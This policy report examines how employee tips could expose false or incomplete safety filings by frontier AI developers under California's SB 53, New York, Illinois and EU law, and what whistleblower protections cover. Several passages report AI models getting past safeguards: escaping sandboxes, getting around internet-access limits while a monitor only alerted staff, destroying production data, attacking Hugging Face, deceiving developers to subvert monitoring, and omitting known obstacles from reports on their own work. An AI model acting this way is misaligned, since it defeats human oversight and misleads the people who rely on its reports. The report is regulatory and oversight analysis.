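# Using insider reports to check the accuracy of frontier AI companies' mandatory government reports

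## What AI companies must report, and why officials cannot easily check it

Frontier AI companies train the largest general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. Laws in California and the European Union require these companies to tell governments how they manage the risk that a model contributes to a catastrophe, what they found when they assessed that risk, and which serious incidents have occurred. The companies must also make some of this information public. Similar laws in New York and Illinois take effect in January 2027. A compliance report is any statement a company must publish or file under one of these laws.

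The evidence behind a compliance report stays inside the company, and the agency receives only the report. Suppose a developer reports that it tested whether a new model could help someone build a biological weapon, and that the result fell below the company's own danger threshold. To check this, an official would need to know which version of the model the staff tested, whether they had switched off its safeguards, how long they tried, and whether anyone disputed the conclusion. A summary need not include any of this. The employees who ran the tests or drafted the summary know these details. An employee who passes them to someone able to act on them, inside the company or at an agency, is making an insider report, or tip. Tips are one of the few ways a government can learn that a compliance report is wrong.

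### Which companies and which risks the laws cover

The American laws share most of their definitions, which come from California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. It became law in September 2025 and took effect in January 2026. Its text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as a broadly trained, adaptable AI model whose training, including any later fine-tuning, took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained such a model or begun to, so some duties can apply before the model is finished. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the preceding calendar year. Most of the reporting duties apply only to large frontier developers.

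SB 53 does not require companies to register, so it produces no list of the companies it covers. In July 2026, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, named OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI as examples of developers governed by the state and European laws. The group can change at any time. According to *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, by the law firm Crowell & Moring, only a handful of models had exceeded 10^26 operations at the time of writing in 2026, but analysts projected about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. A list from January 2026 misses any company that has since begun a large enough training run, and the revenue test switches to 2026 sales in January 2027. Crowell & Moring reads the state laws as covering any developer whose models are accessible to users in those states, wherever the developer is located.

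New York and Illinois will probably produce the first official lists of large developers. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state unless they have a disclosure statement on file that names the company, its main owners and its contacts for official inquiries. They must renew it every two years. Starting in January 2027, Illinois will require a similar statement, renewed every year.

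SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage. The harm must involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; acting without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or evading the control of its developer or user. The definition excludes risks from information that is publicly accessible elsewhere in much the same form and from lawful activity of the federal government.

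A critical safety incident, the event that triggers an urgent report, is any of these:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model), alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury;
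- a frontier model deceives its developer in order to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

Only the deception category can apply before anyone has suffered harm. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis of the bill from its final weeks, lists this narrowing among the changes legislators made to meet opponents' objections. Under the first category, a company would not have to tell California that a thief had copied a model's weights if nobody was hurt. The threshold also excludes much of what has happened so far. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* describes disclosures of test models escaping their sandboxes and agents destroying production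 data, none of which caused mass casualties or billions in damage. Unless someone was injured, a company would have to report events like these only under the deception category. The company's own staff first judge whether a model "deceived" its developer and whether the episode showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. If they decide the episode does not qualify, the agency receives no report to examine.

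The European rules are broader. The EU AI Act's threshold for its most demanding duties is 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure. METR notes that the European AI Office can exempt a model above that threshold or include one below it. The accompanying Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act, adds harmful manipulation to the list of risks. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed its safety and security chapter. Meta declined to sign and must show by other means that it complies with the Act.

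### The reports themselves

The table lists the main duties. The Illinois entries are based on the General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), and the European entries are based on METR's comparison of the four regimes.

| Report | Who receives it | When | Does the public see it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI framework (California; New York from 2027; Illinois from 2028) | Anyone: it goes on the company's website | Yearly review; 30 days to publish a material change | Yes, with redactions |
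| Transparency report on a model (California; New York and Illinois from 2027) | Anyone: it goes on the company's website | By the release of a new or substantially modified model | Yes, with redactions |
| Summary of catastrophic risk from internal use (same states and dates) | California: Office of Emergency Services. New York: Department of Financial Services. Illinois: Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule | No |
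| Critical safety incident report (same states and dates) | The same agencies; in Illinois also the Attorney General | California: 15 days. New York and Illinois: 72 hours. All three: 24 hours, to a suitable authority, where death or serious injury is imminent | No; agencies issue anonymised yearly summaries |
| EU safety and security framework, and model report | European AI Office | Model report before the model goes on the EU market | A summary, where assessing or reducing the risk requires it |
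| EU serious incident report | European AI Office | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | No |

The other required reports build on the frontier AI framework, in which a large developer describes how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk. The framework covers, among other things, the thresholds for deciding that a model is dangerous, the safeguards that follow, the use of outside testers, the protection of model weights from theft, and the response to incidents. SB 53 requires the developer to follow its framework but largely lets it decide the contents. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted that the bill sets no specific standards for these disclosures and only requires companies to explain whether and how they manage the risks. New York requires somewhat more, because a company must describe "in detail" how it "handles" each topic, while California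 asks how it "approaches" them.

Every frontier developer must issue a transparency report with each new model, giving basic facts such as the release date, intended uses and any restrictions on use. Large developers must also summarize the catastrophic-risk assessments they carried out under their framework, the results, how much outside evaluators took part, and the other steps they took to follow the framework. A system card, the technical document that developers already publish with a new model, is enough if it contains this information. Illinois also calls for the summaries to be machine-readable, to make checking easier.

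Summaries of risk from internal use cover models that the company's own staff are running, sometimes long before any release. A model that writes code or runs experiments inside the company could circumvent oversight there even if no customer ever used it. Outsiders have the least information about these models, because academics and rival firms can test a model and compare their findings with the transparency report once it is on sale, but not while it exists only on the developer's servers. The public does not see the summaries either. An earlier version of SB 53 would have made risk assessments of internally used models public, but legislators moved them into confidential filings, according to the committee's list of late changes. Companies also partly control the timing of the summaries. A large developer in California may specify another reasonable schedule by informing the Office of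 Emergency Services in writing, whereas in New York the state office has to agree.

Incident reports are short. California asks for the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use. The states' reporting deadlines start at different points. California's 15 days start when the developer discovers the incident. New York's 72 hours start when the company determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has, and Illinois uses only the reasonable-belief test. Putting off a formal conclusion therefore doesn't extend the deadline in New York or Illinois, but to prove that a company reported late, an agency has to find out what its staff knew and when.

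European reports go into more depth. According to METR's summary of the Code of Practice, companies must report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure within 2 days, a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of model weights, within 5, a death within 10, and serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment within 15. They must send updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, then a final report within 60 days that analyses the root cause and the chain of events. The European model report must also describe the model's architecture and capabilities, document how the company analysed the risks, and justify accepting them. An AI Office official therefore has more claims to check against one another than a Californian official does, although the company writes all of them. Signatories have had to follow the Code since August 2025, and the AI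 Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026.

### What the receiving agency lacks

SB 53 requires only summaries of assessments, and it does not empower the Office of Emergency Services to enter a developer's premises, question its staff or demand the test records behind a filing. Any investigative powers the Attorney General has come from other laws, and using them requires some reason to suspect a particular company of a particular falsehood. The Office must review the incident reports that developers send. It may also review reports that members of the public submit through the same mechanism, but outsiders will seldom know of an incident inside a laboratory.

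In published documents, a developer may also redact whatever it must to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It has to describe the character of each redaction and its justification, as far as those same concerns permit, and keep the unredacted information in its own files for five years.

The legislature removed many of the outside checks that might have filled this gap before it passed SB 53. According to the committee, the bill once required independent audits from 2030, but late amendments removed them. Illinois has since adopted a similar requirement, with yearly audits from 2028. The California amendments also raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million and removed contractors from the whistleblower provisions, leaving fewer people who might tell the state that a report was wrong. California's system therefore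 depends heavily on what developers choose to write and on whether a fairly small group of employees is willing to contradict them.

### The ban on false statements

SB 53 makes certain false statements illegal, which gives these employees a basis for reporting them. No frontier developer, whatever its revenue, may make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its frontier models or about its management of that risk. Large frontier developers also may not make materially false or misleading statements about whether they have implemented and complied with their frontier AI framework. This second ban applies only to large developers because only they must have a framework. The act does not define "materially", but in practice a false statement is material if it is important enough to change how a regulator would judge the report. The act exempts statements that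 were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances.

The first ban also applies to smaller frontier developers, but the act's civil penalties clause covers only large ones, so a smaller company that lied about catastrophic risk would break the law without facing a fine under it. New York and Illinois have adopted both bans in nearly the same words.

On their face, SB 53's bans cover a blog post or an executive's remarks to a journalist as well as formal filings such as a transparency report or a confidential summary for the Office of Emergency Services. They also change what an employee has to know. If a company's framework promises outside testing before every major release, and the company skips the testing but reports that it followed the framework, an engineer who was there needs to know only that the testing did not take place. The engineer does not have to show that the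 model is dangerous, which is a hard scientific question on which colleagues may honestly disagree.

The ideas behind this arrangement slightly predate the statutes. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt et al., 2024) proposed that developers report safety-critical information to government, industry and civil society. In October 2024, Dean Ball, a policy writer, and Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI earlier that year, argued in TIME for both disclosure duties and whistleblower protections.

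A 2024 California bill, SB 1047, would have created a state board to oversee frontier developers, issue guidance and set auditing standards. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it and convened a group of experts, whose report on frontier AI policy appeared in June 2025. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described SB 53 as an attempt to carry out that report's recommendations with a "very light-touch approach" focused on transparency. In the act's findings, the legislature names both whistleblower protections and public information-sharing as key tools for transparency.

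Anthropic's 2025 transparency proposal argued for making it illegal for a company to lie about compliance with its framework, so that existing whistleblower law would apply. That law generally protects people who report a violation of law, and an employee who reveals a broken promise has no violation to report unless a statute makes the false claim illegal. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September 2025. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic supports California's AI law*, the company would have preferred a federal law but thought Washington was too slow.

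### Federal proposals to override the state laws

A federal statute could preempt (override) much of this state law and abolish some of the reports that insiders are in a position to check. By its own terms, SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it.

Federal attempts to preempt state AI laws have so far failed or stopped short of legislation. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) recounts. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and cut off some federal broadband money to states with "onerous" ones. The White House released a legislative framework in March 2026, and in July the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a proposed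 statement that federal law already implicitly preempts some state AI rules. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) notes that none of these is a statute. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) says neither the president nor the commission has the power to preempt state law.

Congress is the more serious threat to the state reports. Kelley (2026), in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*, reported on a bipartisan House draft in June. On 23 July Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act, which covers developers above the same 10^26 threshold. According to Broadband Breakfast, section 9(b) of the act would bar states from placing "new substantive obligations" on developers for risk disclosure, outside audits or incident reporting,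 which make up most of what SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 require.

In October 2026, Anthropic circulated its own draft bill to a few congressional offices, and Politico obtained it. According to Business Today, the bill would override state and local rules on public risk disclosures, third-party audits and critical incident reporting. Developers would instead establish safety frameworks, publish transparency reports, maintain whistleblower protections and report critical safety incidents to the federal Commerce Department, and registered evaluators would assess them periodically. Some reports would therefore survive in federal form, but the quarterly summaries of risk from internal use might not. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) lists no equivalent among the federal duties, although a law firm's short summary could easily have left one out.

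The draft drew sharp criticism. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to Congress* contrasted it with the company's statement in June that states should keep full authority to legislate "absent a strong federal law". In *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, thezvi quotes Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI, who thought the bill reasonable but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, chiefly because it gives officials almost no power to write detailed rules and less power to shut down a model in an emergency. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that preemption of state law should be narrow and come only with a very strong federal standard. In a statement reproduced in thezvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, he added that the draft leaves states free to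 pass whistleblower laws and that the company would revise its wording on preemption.

Leaving whistleblower law to the states protects employees less than it appears to. SB 53's special protections cover disclosures that a developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger through catastrophic risk, or that the developer has violated the act's own reporting chapter. If a federal law displaced that chapter, the second protection would cover little, even if the whistleblower section remained in force. California's general whistleblower statute, which also covers violations of federal law, could still protect an employee who exposed a false report to the Commerce Department, but only if the federal act made the falsehood a violation. Anthropic considered that step necessary in its 2025 proposal.

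Democrats, who have largely resisted preemption, won both chambers of Congress in the November 2026 midterms. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trahan is reworking the FRONTIER Act and may advance it without Obernolte. On 19 November she released an outline that replaces section 9(b) with "floor preemption", under which state laws more protective than the federal one would stand and weaker ones would give way. Stricter state reporting duties should then survive, but someone would have to decide which duties are stricter, and Trahan had not released the full text by the end of November. The new version would also expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit requirements for AI systems that help build their successors. John Thune, Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz have a separate Senate draft on catastrophic AI risk, according to The News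 International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) calls the scope and timing of any new law uncertain, with a Republican still in the White House.

SB 53 already contains a provision that could also leave California without incident reports. The Office of Emergency Services can designate a federal incident-reporting rule as equivalent to or stricter than California's, and a developer that follows that rule then satisfies the state requirement, even if the rule doesn't require any report to California. New York's version of this clause requires developers to send the state a copy of each federal report when they file it. California's has no such condition, so its officials might not receive even the short and plain statement they would compare with an employee's account.

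## How a report can be wrong, and which employees would know

To show that a compliance report is wrong, an employee has to point to a discrepancy, meaning a specific difference between what the company reported and what its own records or staff show. For example, the company may have reported finishing a test in March when the test log begins in May. An official could settle that by comparing the report with the log. A complaint that management is careless about biological risk is too general to count as a discrepancy. The relevant documents, and the employees who have seen them, depend on how the report is wrong.

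### Five kinds of error

| Error | Invented example | Records that would show it | Staff who see those records |
|---|---|---|---|
| False fact | The company reports that outside experts attacked the model's safeguards for four weeks. They had four days. | Outside testers' contracts and access logs | Evaluation staff; managers who deal with outside testers |
| Omitted result | The company ran six tests of help with biological weapons and summarises five. The sixth crossed its danger threshold. | Test plans, evaluation logs, earlier drafts of the report | Evaluation staff; the report's writers |
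| True but misleading selection | The company reports that the model refused 99% of dangerous requests, but counts only requests that made no attempt to trick it. | The full set of results, drafts, reviewers' comments | Evaluation staff; writers and reviewers |
| Safeguard never carried out | The company reports that a monitor checks all internal use. Nobody ever connected it to one team's servers. | Security tickets, system settings, launch approvals | Infrastructure and security engineers |
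| Incident never filed, or filed late | Staff conclude on 1 March that a model deceived them in a way the law covers. The company files in April, or not at all. | Security tickets, incident chat channels, notes of the meeting that classified the event | Incident responders; the lawyers who decide whether to file |

A false factual claim is usually the easiest error to prove, because one record can contradict it. But many such errors are too trivial to change a regulator's view, and some claims are too vague to contradict. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, quotes both precise and vague claims from the system card for two recent OpenAI models. The staff who scored the tests could confirm or dispute OpenAI's conclusion that Astra meets its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement and that Sol does not. OpenAI also wrote that it had applied its "strongest safeguards yet", which no log could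 refute unless the company had an agreed way to measure strength.

A large developer that leaves an assessment result out of its transparency report breaches the duty to summarise results, and may also break the law by making the rest of the report misleading. The rule for confidential summaries of internal use is looser. According to the text in AGORA, the developer must send the state a summary of "any assessment" of the risk from internal use. Read literally, this allows the developer to leave out a model that nobody assessed. An employee who notices that a model is missing would have to look instead at the company's framework, which must describe how the company assesses that risk.

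A misleading selection is harder to prove because every sentence in the report may be true. The witness has to know the whole set of results and explain what a reader would wrongly conclude from the published part. Drafts help a great deal. An early version that includes a bad result, with a reviewer's comment asking the writer to remove it, shows that somebody chose to leave it out, though the reason may have been length.

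Outsiders can check only some of a company's safeguards. Fortune (2026) reported that when OpenAI launched its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, the company announced protections including safety training, automated monitoring and enforcement that draws on threat intelligence. OpenAI also described a setting that lets users choose which websites the model may reach. Any customer can try that setting, but only staff can see whether the monitoring runs.

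A safeguard can also exist but fail. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's launch safety reports until he resigned in the autumn of 2026, gave an example in an essay summarised in Globes' *בכיר נוסף עוזב את OpenAI ומזהיר*. A model in training got around the limits on its internet access. The monitoring system was supposed to shut the model down automatically, but it only alerted staff. Robinson added that Anthropic had acknowledged accidentally disabling some of its protections through wrong settings. The public knows about these failures because the companies disclosed them. Until someone notices such a fault, a company can wrongly but honestly report that the safeguard works. Once an engineer has opened a ticket about the fault, a manager who has read the ticket cannot honestly repeat that claim in the next report.

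If a company does not report an incident, an employee has to prove both that the incident happened and that no report was filed. Security tickets can show what happened and when staff understood it, but only the company's lawyers and the receiving agency know whether a report was filed. A report can also go out of date. Under SB 53, a developer that learns more about an incident after filing "may" file an amended report, so an account that was accurate when filed can stay in the state's files long after staff know it is wrong.

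A report can contain errors that no employee knows about. The system card that thezvi quotes also reports that the GPT-6.2 models were more likely than their predecessor to omit known obstacles when reporting on their own work. If a company has a model run safety tests and write up the results, the model could leave out a failed run. The omission could then reach the government without any employee knowing, so no insider could report it.

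### Good faith, and what managers knew

The good-faith exception to SB 53's ban on false statements applies only if the statement was both honest and reasonable. A manager who signs off a summary without asking whether the tests have finished may be honest, but the statement is probably not reasonable. The exception doesn't cover a manager who knows that the tests never took place, even if a spreadsheet would have convinced anyone else that they did.

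A log that contradicts the report can show that the report is wrong, but it may not show that managers knew. The company can reply that whoever wrote the sentence had reasonable grounds to believe it, for example because the head of the evaluation team had assured them it was true. An investigator can answer this with evidence of what managers knew, such as a message warning a manager before the filing, a draft from which somebody deleted a correct figure, or a ticket that a manager closed without fixing the problem. An employee may be the only person outside management who knows that such a message exists.

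The date of a warning matters as much as its content, because a warning bears on whether the company filed in good faith only if it was sent before the filing. But the internal-use summaries are normally quarterly, so a warning that came too late for one summary is evidence against good faith in the next if the company repeats the claim.

The act does not say whose good faith counts. In a large company, the person who writes a statement may be honest while a colleague who supplied the information was not. Or five people may each know one fact that is harmless alone, but the five facts together show that the report is false. A court would have to decide whether the company can still claim the good-faith exception. An employee who can show that a particular person knew the truth and approved the statement avoids most of that argument.

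The exception does not cover the separate duties to follow the framework and to report incidents. If a company commits to a test in its framework and then skips it, it has broken the law whatever its managers believed. Knowledge still matters for incidents because California's 15-day reporting deadline runs from discovery, so the witness has to help establish when the company discovered the incident.

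### An invented example

In an invented example, a developer's summary for April to June contains the sentence "We tested every model for catastrophic risk before any employee used it." An engineer who runs the company's servers read that sentence when a colleague asked her to check some dates in a draft. Her deployment log shows that a model called R-7 became available to 300 employees on 6 April. The evaluation database lists the first dangerous-capability test of R-7 on 20 April.

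If her records are authentic, she can prove that the company made R-7 available on 6 April and that the database she can see contains no earlier test. That is a good reason to doubt the sentence. She cannot prove that the sentence survived into the version the state received, that nobody tested R-7 somewhere she has no access to, or that the person who approved the summary knew about the gap. Several innocent explanations also remain, and each depends on a different record:

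- The 300 employees were testing the model and not working with it. Records of who used R-7, and for what, would settle this. SB 53 does not count giving a model to a third party mainly for evaluation as deployment, and the company may have drawn the same line for its own staff.
- An outside firm tested R-7 in March under another name. A digital fingerprint of the model's weights would show whether the two were identical.
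- The company tested a nearly identical predecessor, and its framework allows it to carry results over after small changes. The framework and the record of changes would show whether that rule applied.
- The test on 20 April was a repeat, and the database shows only the latest run. The full test history would show the first.
- The company counts only extensive use as "use". SB 53 itself asks frameworks to cover the decision to use a model "extensively" inside the company. Any definitions in the filing would matter here.

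If none of these explanations holds, the sentence is false, but the writer may have relied on a reasonable assurance from the evaluation team. Suppose another record shows that on 9 April the engineer wrote to the head of evaluations that R-7 was in use and untested, and the head of evaluations replied that his team would catch up after the launch. If he then approved the summary in July, the company would find it very hard to claim that he made the statement in good faith.

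Whether the falsehood is material depends on what R-7 could do. If R-7 was a small model, weaker than others the company had already tested, two weeks without testing might not change a regulator's view. If it was the company's most capable model and could write and run code on internal systems, those two weeks are the kind of risk the summaries are supposed to cover. The engineer may not know which was the case, but someone on the evaluation team would.

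### Few employees see both the facts and the filing

The engineer in the example was lucky to see the draft. SB 53 requires the Office of Emergency Services to restrict the summaries to staff with "a specific need to know". The act also exempts the summaries, the incident reports and covered employees' tips from California's public records law, so an employee cannot request a copy of what her company filed.

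The division of work inside a company also makes it harder for any one employee to recognize a false report. Infrastructure engineers know when a model went live, evaluators know what the tests found, security staff know what went wrong, and writers and lawyers know what the company told the state. An engineer can have records that disprove a statement in the filing without knowing that the company made it, and the person who wrote the statement may have no access to those records. Senior managers and lawyers are the most likely to know both what happened and what the company reported, but they are few and often took part in the decisions that a tip would expose.

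Public reports are the easiest for insiders to check, because any employee can read the framework or a system card on the company's website and compare it with what she saw at work. But journalists, academics and watchdog groups already read those reports. Insiders have the most trouble checking the confidential filings, which nobody else can check.

California's anonymised yearly summaries of incidents, which begin in January 2027, might help slightly. If a summary showed that the Office had reviewed no incidents that year, an employee who had worked on one would know that something was missing. If it showed three, she couldn't tell whether hers was included, because all three could belong to other companies. She might also have to wait a year for the summary.

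*Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, from the Institute for Law and AI, reads California law as protecting any employee who has "reasonable cause to believe" that a violation occurred, so she does not need to be certain that a report is missing or false. Its examples of violations include misleading statements, transparency reports that lack required information, and incidents that the company failed to report. This standard makes it easier for her to speak up without having seen the filing, but she still doesn't know what the filing says. If she worked on an incident and doubts that the company reported it, her tip may be protected, and the agency can check it against its own files in minutes. The agency has much less to work with if she doubts the accuracy of a summary she has never read.

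### Letting staff read filings, or making them sign

The confidentiality rules bind the state and do not stop a developer from showing its filings to its own staff. LawAI points out that employees who do not know the company has reported an imminent danger may report it to the Attorney General themselves, so the company can avoid needless tips by telling them.

In the simplest version, the company sends a receipt to everyone who worked on an incident, saying that it filed a report, on what date and under which category, without circulating the text. Staff could then spot a missing or late report almost immediately, but the receipt would not help them spot a false report that was filed on time.

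Staff can catch false content only if they read the filing, or at least the part about their work. A company could send each passage to the people who ran the test or built the safeguard and give them a few days to correct it. This would catch many honest mistakes before the state received the filing, which is probably a larger benefit than catching lies. But people who see only their own passages can't tell whether the report as a whole misleads by leaving things out. Sending the whole document to more people increases the risk of a leak, and an internal-use summary may describe how a model got past the company's controls. Companies already worry about leaks. OpenAI dismissed three researchers around the time Robinson left, for what Mint describes as policy violations involving sensitive information. A wide readership could also encourage lawyers to write vaguer summaries, which would be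 harder to prove false.

Named signatures address the good-faith problem more directly. If the head of evaluations signs the statement about testing and the head of security signs the statement about monitoring, an investigator knows whom to ask, and neither can later say that the other was responsible. A careful signatory will also ask the people below her to confirm their parts in writing, which creates records of who knew what. But the signature could become a formality, or senior managers could push it down to a junior employee who has little power to change the report and will take the blame if it is wrong. Having to sign may also discourage people from asking awkward questions. Requiring signatories to list what they checked would reduce this risk, but would add work every quarter.

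Any review of an incident report before filing has to be short, because New York and Illinois allow only 72 hours. A company that spends two days collecting comments has little time left to fix the report. A sensible compromise would be to file first, let the employees who responded to the incident read the report afterwards, and send the agency a correction if they find a mistake.

### The Midas Project and GPT-5.3-Codex

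The first public accusation under SB 53 came from outside the accused company. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that the Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of breaking its own Preparedness Framework when it released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026. The framework rates models by how much harm they could do and requires extra safeguards at each level.

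OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* said this was the first launch OpenAI had treated as "High" for cybersecurity. OpenAI did not have definitive evidence that the model had reached the High threshold, but it activated "the associated safeguards". The Midas Project argued that these should have included protections against misbehavior by the model itself, such as deceiving its developers, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do. It found no sign that OpenAI had put those protections in place before release.

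OpenAI replied that it had not needed the protections. It reads the framework as requiring them only when High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, meaning the ability to work independently for extended periods. It conceded that the wording was ambiguous and said it had tried to clarify the intent in the system card. It also said that, based on proxy tests and the judgement of internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown long-range autonomy. OpenAI acknowledged that it has no definitive way to measure such autonomy.

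The Midas Project answered that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously, so OpenAI could not be sure that the new model lacked this ability. It added that if the rules were unclear, the company should have clarified them before the release. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety advocacy group, found the wording unambiguous. The Attorney General's office declined to confirm or deny any investigation.

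Outsiders could make this accusation because the framework and the system card were both public. The two sides mostly agree about what OpenAI did but disagree about what its framework required. Public documents can't do much more to resolve that disagreement, but insiders could. Earlier drafts of the framework might show whether its authors meant both conditions to apply. Notes from the Safety Advisory Group might show whether its members had always read the framework that way or adopted the reading when the launch was near. A long-standing reading would strongly support a good-faith defence, while one adopted near the launch would damage it. Evaluation staff could also say how well the proxy tests measured autonomy and whether anyone had objected to the conclusion.

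A similar argument followed in July 2026, after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Calvin told Fortune (2026) that a model OpenAI was using internally appeared to have met the framework's "Critical" level for cybersecurity, which requires further safeguards to be in place before development continues. The Midas Project's founder agreed. This time the outsiders had no system card to compare with the framework, and they could make their case only because the attack had become public. They would have needed employees to tell them when OpenAI's staff first thought the model might be Critical and what they did about it.

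### Robinson's criticism of OpenAI

The Atlantic published Robinson's essay, *I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken*, in early October 2026. In the passages that thezvi reproduces, Robinson wrote that he had led the drafting of OpenAI's current Preparedness Framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 frontier launches. He therefore knew what the company had claimed. If the framework he drafted is the one that applied in February, he could probably also say what its disputed passage was supposed to mean.

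David Robinson's complaint is that OpenAI's safety work is not good enough. He did not accuse the company of filing or publishing a false report in any passage that thezvi, Mint or Globes quotes or summarises. The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* quotes him as writing that OpenAI is "failing to achieve the level of care that I believe is needed". He objected to releasing systems and only then strengthening the safeguards as problems emerge, and wrote that AI companies work with "far less redundancy and rigor" than nuclear plants, as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*. As far as he knew, he had never met a colleague at OpenAI with experience of making aircraft or reactors safe. In an NPR interview, published as WBOI's *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken'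 tech culture* (2026), he again named no false statement, and asked for a system in which one tired employee ticking the wrong box cannot cause a disaster.

These judgements measure OpenAI against a standard that Robinson thinks it ought to meet, whereas a discrepancy is a mismatch between what a company says and what it does. Because developers largely write their own frameworks, a company can describe a thin safety programme accurately, follow it faithfully and comply with the law. Tyler Johnston, the founder of The Midas Project, made the same point when he described how little the act requires: a company must adopt a plan of its choice, communicate honestly about it and not violate it. Joshua Achiam, who works at OpenAI, called the core of Robinson's critique "substantial and correct", but an agency could agree with him and still have no false statement to pursue.

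One of Robinson's complaints even assumes that OpenAI's warnings were candid. According to Sina's *原OpenAI安全负责人戴维·罗宾逊“炮轰”老东家* (2026), which relays a Business Insider report, he objected that the company kept publishing warnings about its models and then trained and deployed them anyway. If a company reports a danger accurately and goes ahead, the remedy is a stricter rule about what it may release, not a correction to the report.

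A judgement like Robinson's can still lead an agency to a discrepancy if it prompts a narrower question. Suppose a company promises in its framework that a monitor will automatically stop a model that breaks its limits, and an employee knows that the monitor only sends an alert. "Our safeguards lack redundancy" then becomes a claim that the agency can check by comparing one sentence in the framework with one system setting. The agency could examine OpenAI's answer to Robinson in the same way. The company said that it makes sure its models "don't become more capable than we can safely manage and secure", which is too general for any record to contradict. But it also said that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. If an employee had the minutes of a meeting at which managers refused the safety team's request for a pause, the agency could compare them with that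 statement.

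## Which insiders the law protects, and whom they may tell

If the engineer who found the two-week gap in R-7's testing works in California and decides to tell someone, two sections of the state's Labor Code limit what her employer may do in response. Section 1102.5, the general whistleblower law, applies in every industry, while Section 1107.1, which SB 53 added, applies only to frontier developers. Each section protects her only if she reports the kind of information it covers to a recipient it lists.

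### California's two layers

| | Section 1102.5 | Section 1107.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Who may report | Any employee | Covered employees: those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents |
| What they may report | A suspected violation of a state or federal statute, or of a local, state or federal rule | A suspected violation of SB 53's reporting chapter, or a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk |
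| Whom they may tell | Any government or law enforcement agency; a manager; a colleague with authority to investigate or correct the problem | The Attorney General; a federal authority; a manager; another covered employee with authority to investigate or correct the problem |

SB 53 made a materially false compliance report illegal, so any employee who reasonably suspects one may now report it under section 1102.5. Under section 1107.1 (text on FindLaw), the new protections for covered employees do not limit other employees' right to report violations of the act. The R-7 engineer runs servers and may not be a covered employee, but she can report the false sentence either way.

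The older law also protects people while a report is still in draft. According to Justia's *2024 California Code* (2024), it applies even if reporting problems is part of the employee's job, as it is for evaluation staff. An employer may not punish someone because it believes she "may disclose" a violation, even if she has not yet contacted anyone. It also may not punish her for refusing to take part in a violation. For example, a writer can refuse a manager's order to delete a bad test result from a summary if the deletion would break the law. A later employer may not punish an employee for a report she made in an earlier job, which matters in an industry with only a few large employers.

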